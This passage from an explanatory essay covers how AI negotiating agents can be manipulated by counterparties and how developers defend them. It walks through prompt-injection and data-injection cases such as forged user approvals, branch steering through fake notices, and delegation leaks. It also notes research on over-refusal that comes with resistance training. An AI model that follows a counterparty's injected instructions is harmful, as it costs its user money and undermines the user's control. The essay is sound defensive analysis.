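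A test by Geng and colleagues supports this. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two contradictory instructions and stated which had priority. Stating the priority helped, while general caution couldn't have, because no response satisfied both instructions.

Besides accepting or rejecting a claim, an agent can ask for a photo of the brake pads, check the marketplace's rules or make a counter-offer that would be sensible whether or not the claim is true. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts about clarification raised the share of responses that asked for it from 32.3% to 47.4%. Their calculation of *d*′ counts these responses, like full compliance, as non-refusals. In a negotiation, a good question may be the best response, because the answer gives the agent better evidence than the original message.

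Bargaining is harder in one respect, because a buyer can learn which claims get past the agent. A prompt that raised *d*′ against a fixed list of claims might stop helping once buyers adapt. The evidence on the newest models is also thin. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, so one changed answer could move a refusal rate by at least three percentage points.

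The method carries over well. A developer could give an agent equal numbers of similarly worded true and false claims, along with the facts needed to check them, and then vary the system prompt. A warning about manipulation has improved the agent's judgement if the agent rejects more of only the false claims, but has mostly made it suspicious if it rejects more of both kinds.

### A user who changes the floor

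Now suppose the neighbour who promised $60 buys a different bicycle, and the user's only remaining alternative is a scrap dealer who pays $20. The user messages the agent to take the buyer's $55. If the agent treats every attempt to lower the floor as manipulation, it will hold out for $60. If the buyer then leaves, the user will have to sell to the scrap dealer for $35 less than the buyer offered.

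A false report that the user accepts $55 would look much the same. If the agent believed it while the neighbour's offer still stood, the user would lose $5. Let *g* be the probability that the change is genuine, and suppose that asking the user costs $1 in time and annoyance and that the buyer will wait for the answer. The expected losses are:

- 35*g* if the agent ignores the change;
- 5(1 − *g*) if it follows the change;
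- 1 if it asks.

Asking is best when *g* is between about 3% and 80%. The agent should ignore the message only if it is almost certainly false, and follow it without asking only if it is probably genuine. These thresholds depend on the invented amounts. Here, ignoring a genuine message costs seven times as much as following a fake one, so ignoring all late changes is a poor policy even when most of them are fake.

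Project Deal couldn't test whether users can still steer their agents during a negotiation, because no participant could intervene once trading had begun. Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should work that way. A useful test would send the agent a genuine change of instructions from the user in some negotiations and a buyer's false report of the same change in others, then count how often the agent acts on each.

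### When steering and resistance conflict

Such a test would also show whether an agent has to become less steerable in order to resist manipulation. Let *H* now be the share of the user's genuine changes that the agent follows, and *F* the share of the buyer's forged ones. If a template mixes the user's and the buyer's words so that the agent can't tell them apart, *H* and *F* must be equal. An agent that follows 90% of its user's changes will then follow 90% of the buyer's forgeries, and it can resist more forgeries only by ignoring more of the user's changes. If the agent could tell the two sources apart well (*d*′ = 4) and had no bias either way, it would follow about 98% of genuine changes and 2% of forged ones. A developer whose agent is bad at recognising sources may therefore think the trade-off is unavoidable, when better recognition would reduce it.

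Much of the evidence for a trade-off fits this explanation. If a model mistakes tool output for a user's message because of its style, as the probes of Ye and colleagues suggest, making it more obedient to its user will also make it more obedient to the buyer. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar trade-off, in which their prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

IH-Challenge provides better evidence that resistance has a real downside, because its training lowered the model's chat win rate. Over-refusal depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. The drop in win rate might have a similar cause, but nobody has shown this.

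An agent sometimes has to be steerable by its own side to resist the counterparty. Rules like those Wang and colleagues drew from bad deals, for example, protect an agent only if it follows them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record in Microsoft's marketplace also suggests that an agent can resist easily recognised manipulation and still do its job.

Some of the conflict would remain even if the agent always knew who had written each sentence. It would know that the story about the lost job came from the buyer, but not whether it was true. If the agent holds firm at $70, it will sometimes lose a sale to an honest buyer who can pay only $65, and the $5 of surplus from that sale. If it gives way, it will sell for $65 to buyers who would have paid $80. Even a better model can't tell these buyers apart from the text if they write the same thing. It can only look for evidence elsewhere or follow its user's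 wishes about which mistake to risk.

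## How much can be enforced outside the model?

A developer can use ordinary software outside the model to block a bad deal, however the buyer talked the agent into it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. One 2025 attack, written as a plausible work email about a restructuring, worked 50% of the time in testing.

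OpenAI reports that filters that classify each incoming text as malicious or harmless before the agent reads it, a commonly suggested defense, usually miss well-developed attacks. It says that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie and some of the lies will work, so the company's software caps the refund. OpenAI also uses *source-and-sink analysis* from security engineering. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that does harm in the wrong context). In ChatGPT, the usual sink is sending private information to a third party. When OpenAI's software detects that this is about to happen, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way.

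In the bicycle sale, the source is the buyer's message, and the main sinks are accepting a price and revealing the $60 floor. The developer can't remove the source or the agent's ability to accept a price, because an agent that can't read or accept offers can't sell anything. The developer can only restrict what the agent reads and put checks on what it accepts or reveals.

### A floor in code

The simplest guard is a program that compares the price with the floor whenever the agent tries to accept an offer. It blocks a sale at $45 whatever the buyer said, but still allows a sale at $61 to a buyer who would pay $80. The check takes almost no compute, and it ensures that no sale leaves the user worse off than selling to the neighbour.

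The user could also set the limit in the code above the reservation price. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers' limits are spread evenly between $60 and $80, and that the agent is so gullible that every buyer talks it down to the coded limit, *L*. The user gains *L* − 60 from each sale and sells to a share (80 − *L*)/20 of buyers:

average surplus = (*L* − 60)(80 − *L*)/20.

The user's average gain per buyer is zero with a limit of $60, $5 at $70 and $1.80 at $78. The best limit for this agent is therefore $70, even though it turns away half the buyers. A better negotiator would lose some good sales under the same limit. To choose a limit, the user also has to know roughly what buyers will pay.

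Limits alone don't make an agent bargain well. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which any offer outside a negotiator's permitted range forfeited that negotiation. The rule applied to every participant, yet their results differed greatly. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Some of these losses had little to do with bargaining, since one model failed mostly by exceeding a 90-second time limit. The test also did not include the strongest commercial models.

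Code can check the agent's outgoing messages too. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, had a model write a message to restart a stalled sales conversation. A program rejected all five attempts for lacking required wording, although a second model acting as reviewer had approved four. There were only five runs, and the researchers knew in advance what wording their simulated customer would accept. The result supports using code to enforce rules this exact.

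### Letting a formula set the price

A stricter design takes pricing away from the model altogether. In Nguyen, Wang and Bras's *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a formula chooses every price a freight broker offers, and a language model, if there is one, only puts the offers into words. The broker is buying transport, so its offers rise. For someone selling a bicycle, the equivalent formula is

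price = start − (start − target) × *t*^(1/β),

where *t* is the share of the available rounds that have passed and β sets how quickly the agent concedes. With a start of $90 and a target of $70, the price halfway through is about $86.50 if β is 0.4, $80 if β is 1, and $74 if β is 3.

The buyer's wording doesn't appear in the formula, so the framing gap should be zero. Some component still has to read the buyer's offer, however. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the design resists injection, but they didn't test any attacks. They compared the design with a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. Savings in the table run from 0, when the broker pays its maximum, to 1, when it pays its minimum.

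| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average savings per deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Deals with carriers that barely conceded | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Withdrawn offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The formula saves more than the model on completed deals, but it completes fewer of them. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the formula scores 0.444 (0.690 average savings × 0.644 completion rate) and the model 0.447 (0.642 × 0.696), which is practically the same. The formula is much cheaper to run, but it lost nearly all the deals with tough carriers. The freight loads were synthetic, and a stronger model might have beaten the formula.

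A counterparty can also exploit a formula just by waiting. The broker's savings averaged 0.811 against cooperative carriers and 0.659 against carriers that hardly conceded until the deadline approached.

The remark about the worn brakes doesn't affect the formula either, unless someone changes its inputs. Nguyen and colleagues designed their formula for targets that change during a negotiation. It finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there, so the agent never takes back a concession. If the user inspected the bicycle and confirmed the wear, they could lower the target from $70 to $66, and the agent would continue from its current price.

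### Translating the buyer's message

Another option is to let the model decide but restrict what it reads. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put a translator between the user's agent and the other side's agent. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the incoming message and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night.
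2. A program checks the form. It removes any field that isn't on the approved list, any option that isn't among the permitted ones, and any text where a number belongs.
3. For names, which nobody can list in advance, the program substitutes a label such as "hotel_1", so a hotel can't smuggle in a command as its name. It restores the real name in outgoing messages.

The deciding model receives only the finished form. A cleverly written message might fool the translating model, but its output has to pass the program's check. Unlike the filters that OpenAI criticises, the translator doesn't need to determine whether a message is malicious.

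A second component replaces details about the user with vaguer ones before the agent sees them, so that a home address becomes a region. A seller could treat the $60 floor the same way, keeping it in the code and giving the agent only a target price. The agent then couldn't disclose the floor, as long as the program didn't reveal it when blocking a sale.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. Security attacks included attempts to change the agent's plans and make it take unauthorised actions. With both components in place, their success rate on GPT-5 fell from 60% to 3%, and that of privacy attacks fell from 85% to 10%. In travel planning, the translator alone reduced the success rate of security attacks from 55% to 1%. Each component added one short model call per turn. The quality of the agents' plans mostly stayed the same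 or improved, perhaps because the agents had less irrelevant text to process.

If the form has fields for price, payment and collection time, the bicycle buyer's message is reduced to "$55, cash, tonight". This removes the invented rule, the "community swap", the lost job and the false report of the user's agreement, but it also removes the true remark about the chain and brake pads.

The developer could add a field for reported defects, with options such as "brakes" and "chain". The remark would then reach the agent, but so would a false complaint. The complaint would also arrive without the pushy language that might have made the agent doubt it. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their translator may make false data more believable in this way. They leave that problem to the measures that markets already use against fraud, such as platform checks, reputation and legal liability.

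The translator also lets a poor offer through if it has the right form. About three quarters of the remaining security failures were like this, mostly in insurance, where the attacker proposed real products or add-ons that the user didn't need. An offer of $61 would also pass, because it is a valid number in the price field.

Limiting a negotiation to numbers doesn't make an agent good at bargaining either. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and models exchanged only numbers in a sale where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. People reliably settled near the middle, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, as sellers, revealed their reservation prices early. These are small, older models, but their weakness didn't depend on the other side's wording.

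Putting offers in a fixed format may protect very little if free text still accompanies them. Wang and colleagues' games combined the two, and the models still accepted heavy losses.

### Keeping the buyer's text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model read the whole message but prevents the message from adding actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes three parts:

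- A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program for the task.
- A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and answers the program's questions about it.
- An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks the developer's rules before every action.

For the bicycle, the program might use the second model to extract the buyer's offer from the message, accept any offer of $72 or more, and otherwise reply with $78. If the buyer's message orders the agent to forward the user's other emails, the order has no effect because the program has no step that forwards email.

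In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured CaMeL's effect on teams of agents running on five models. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might do worse against attackers who adapt.

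On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, partly because the planner has to write the whole program without access to the tools' outputs.

The few attacks that still worked exploited delegation. One agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as coming from its own user. A general assistant could make the same mistake when passing the buyer's message to a specialised negotiating agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent such text through a separate data channel, no attack succeeded, but performance fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

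Other tests of this approach have been less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) tried a simplified version on command-line agents and found no clear security benefit. Progent, a different system that restricts how an agent may use each tool, reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Both results apply only to the versions adapted for that test.

A bigger problem for negotiation is that untrusted text can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. In the formal analysis of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection that never reaches the planner can only corrupt an answer, but a corrupted answer may be all the attacker needs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this *branch steering*. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, and their plans include closing any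 cookie notice that appears. A fake notice could therefore send an agent to an attacker's website through a step that the planner had approved. (Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.)

Branch steering also happens when a sale works as it should, such as when a buyer raises an offer from $55 to $72 and the agent accepts. A design that prevented all branch steering would therefore prevent bargaining.

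*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of commands. They worked 49.1% of the time without a defence. Separating the planner from the data, as CaMeL does, reduced this to 25.0%, and adding rules about where data could go reduced it only to 23.1%. A strict mode that also tracked indirect influence stopped every attack.

Indirect influence includes cases where data determines whether an action happens. If the program accepts an offer because it is at least $72, the buyer has influenced the acceptance. A rule against actions influenced by the buyer would therefore block every sale, so the developer would have to write an exception for offers.

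The marks that record this influence also tend to spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents in which everything an agent produced after reading marked data was also marked. Using more agents, with more direct links between them, kept more of the work unmarked. But the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely. They conclude that such systems need safe ways to remove marks. In the bicycle sale, the price check could remove them. A plain number between $60 and $200 can't contain a command, so the agent can read it without that risk, but the check would still accept a misleading number such as $61.

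More specific rules seem to do less harm to an agent's work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks each action against rules about where its inputs came from. If it blocks an action, it tells the agent what to do instead. In one example, a user wants to buy the same shirt again, and an advertisement in an email tells the agent to buy diet pills. The rule requires the product to come from the user's order history. Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded between 30% and 74% of the time without the defence and between 0.2% and 14% with it, while task success rose by as much as 12.7%. These results depend on having good rules for each task, which the researchers produced with a model's help and partly by hand.

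A similar rule for the bicycle would require the floor to come from the user's own message. If the buyer's false report persuaded the agent to lower the floor to $55, the software would block the change and point the agent to the user's instructions.

### Signatures and approval

Such a rule works only if the software can verify who sent each message, which cryptographic signatures make possible. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined signed messages with three other protections: cleaning the text that passes between agents, giving each agent only the tools its job requires, and monitoring for unusual traffic. Across 14 types of attack, the success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The protections added 4.7% to the response time, and the instruction detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

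This is weak evidence about negotiation. The test system had six agents working on financial documents, ran on models from 2024 and faced a fixed set of 50 messages per attack type. The agents were all on the same side, so an unsigned or forged message was a good sign of trouble. In a negotiation, however, a buyer's agent can put a valid signature on a false complaint about the brakes. Signatures would help more with the false report of the user's agreement, since the buyer couldn't produce the user's signature.

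Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signatures to record what a user has authorised. It calls these records mandates, a narrower meaning than the user's goals and limits as a whole. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe two ways of using them in version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026:

- If the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant signs it. The user then approves that exact order and payment on a screen that no language model controls.
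- If the user is going to be away, the user first approves an *open mandate* that contains limits. The agent later signs a *closed mandate* for one specific order. The merchant and the provider of the payment credentials each check that the order respects the limits.

The closed mandates include a digital fingerprint of the order, so nobody can transfer the approval to a different purchase.

AP2 is for shopping. If the bicycle's buyer approved an open mandate for up to $80, AP2's checks would reject a price of $85. But a seller who talked the buyer's agent up to $79 would get a closed mandate with valid signatures. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't guarantee that a deal reflects what the user wanted, because someone may have manipulated the agent before it signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made the same point about AP2's first version. Aviv and colleagues list 48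 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrate attacks on their own test system. They don't report how often mandates prevent losses.

A seller who had to approve the final deal would stop a sale at $45 and know that nobody had agreed to $55. But $61 would look acceptable to a seller whose floor was $60 and who didn't know the buyer would pay $80. The approval screen would be more useful if it also showed that similar bicycles sell for about $75 and that the agent hadn't yet made a counter-offer.

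Letting agents ask for approval doesn't fully restore the performance lost to strict rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits what agents may do on another's behalf. Enforcing these limits lowered task performance by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. A real user would also take time to answer and might start approving requests without reading them. In a separate test in the same paper, with 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, 18 attacks still succeeded.

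### What a strict design discards

All these measures can stop the agent from doing something its principal has ruled out. With a price floor in the code, the buyer can take at most the user's share of the surplus, even if the model accepts everything the buyer says. But the price can still fall anywhere from $60 to $80, because neither the software nor the agent has access to the buyer's limit.

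Closing more of that range means discarding information. Suppose the brakes are worn and nobody will pay more than $66 for the bicycle. A formula with a target of $70 never sells it, and the user has to sell to the neighbour for $60. An agent that asked the user about the buyer's remark could learn that the brakes were worn, lower its target and sell for $64, so discarding the remark costs the user $4. If the remark is false and the agent believes it, the price might drop from $72 to $64, and the user loses $8. The user can avoid both losses by looking at the brakes before the agent changes its target.

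A form with too few fields would also discard the buyer's interest in the lock, a sincere statement that $61 is final, and the hardship story, which some users would want to hear. The developer could instead sort the buyer's statements by type, sending prices and times straight to the agent as checked fields and turning claims about the goods into questions for the user. The agent could see the remaining claims marked as the buyer's unverified statements, but those claims could not change the floor. This keeps most of the useful information, but it also exposes the model to the buyer's framing again, and the model must decide how to treat it.
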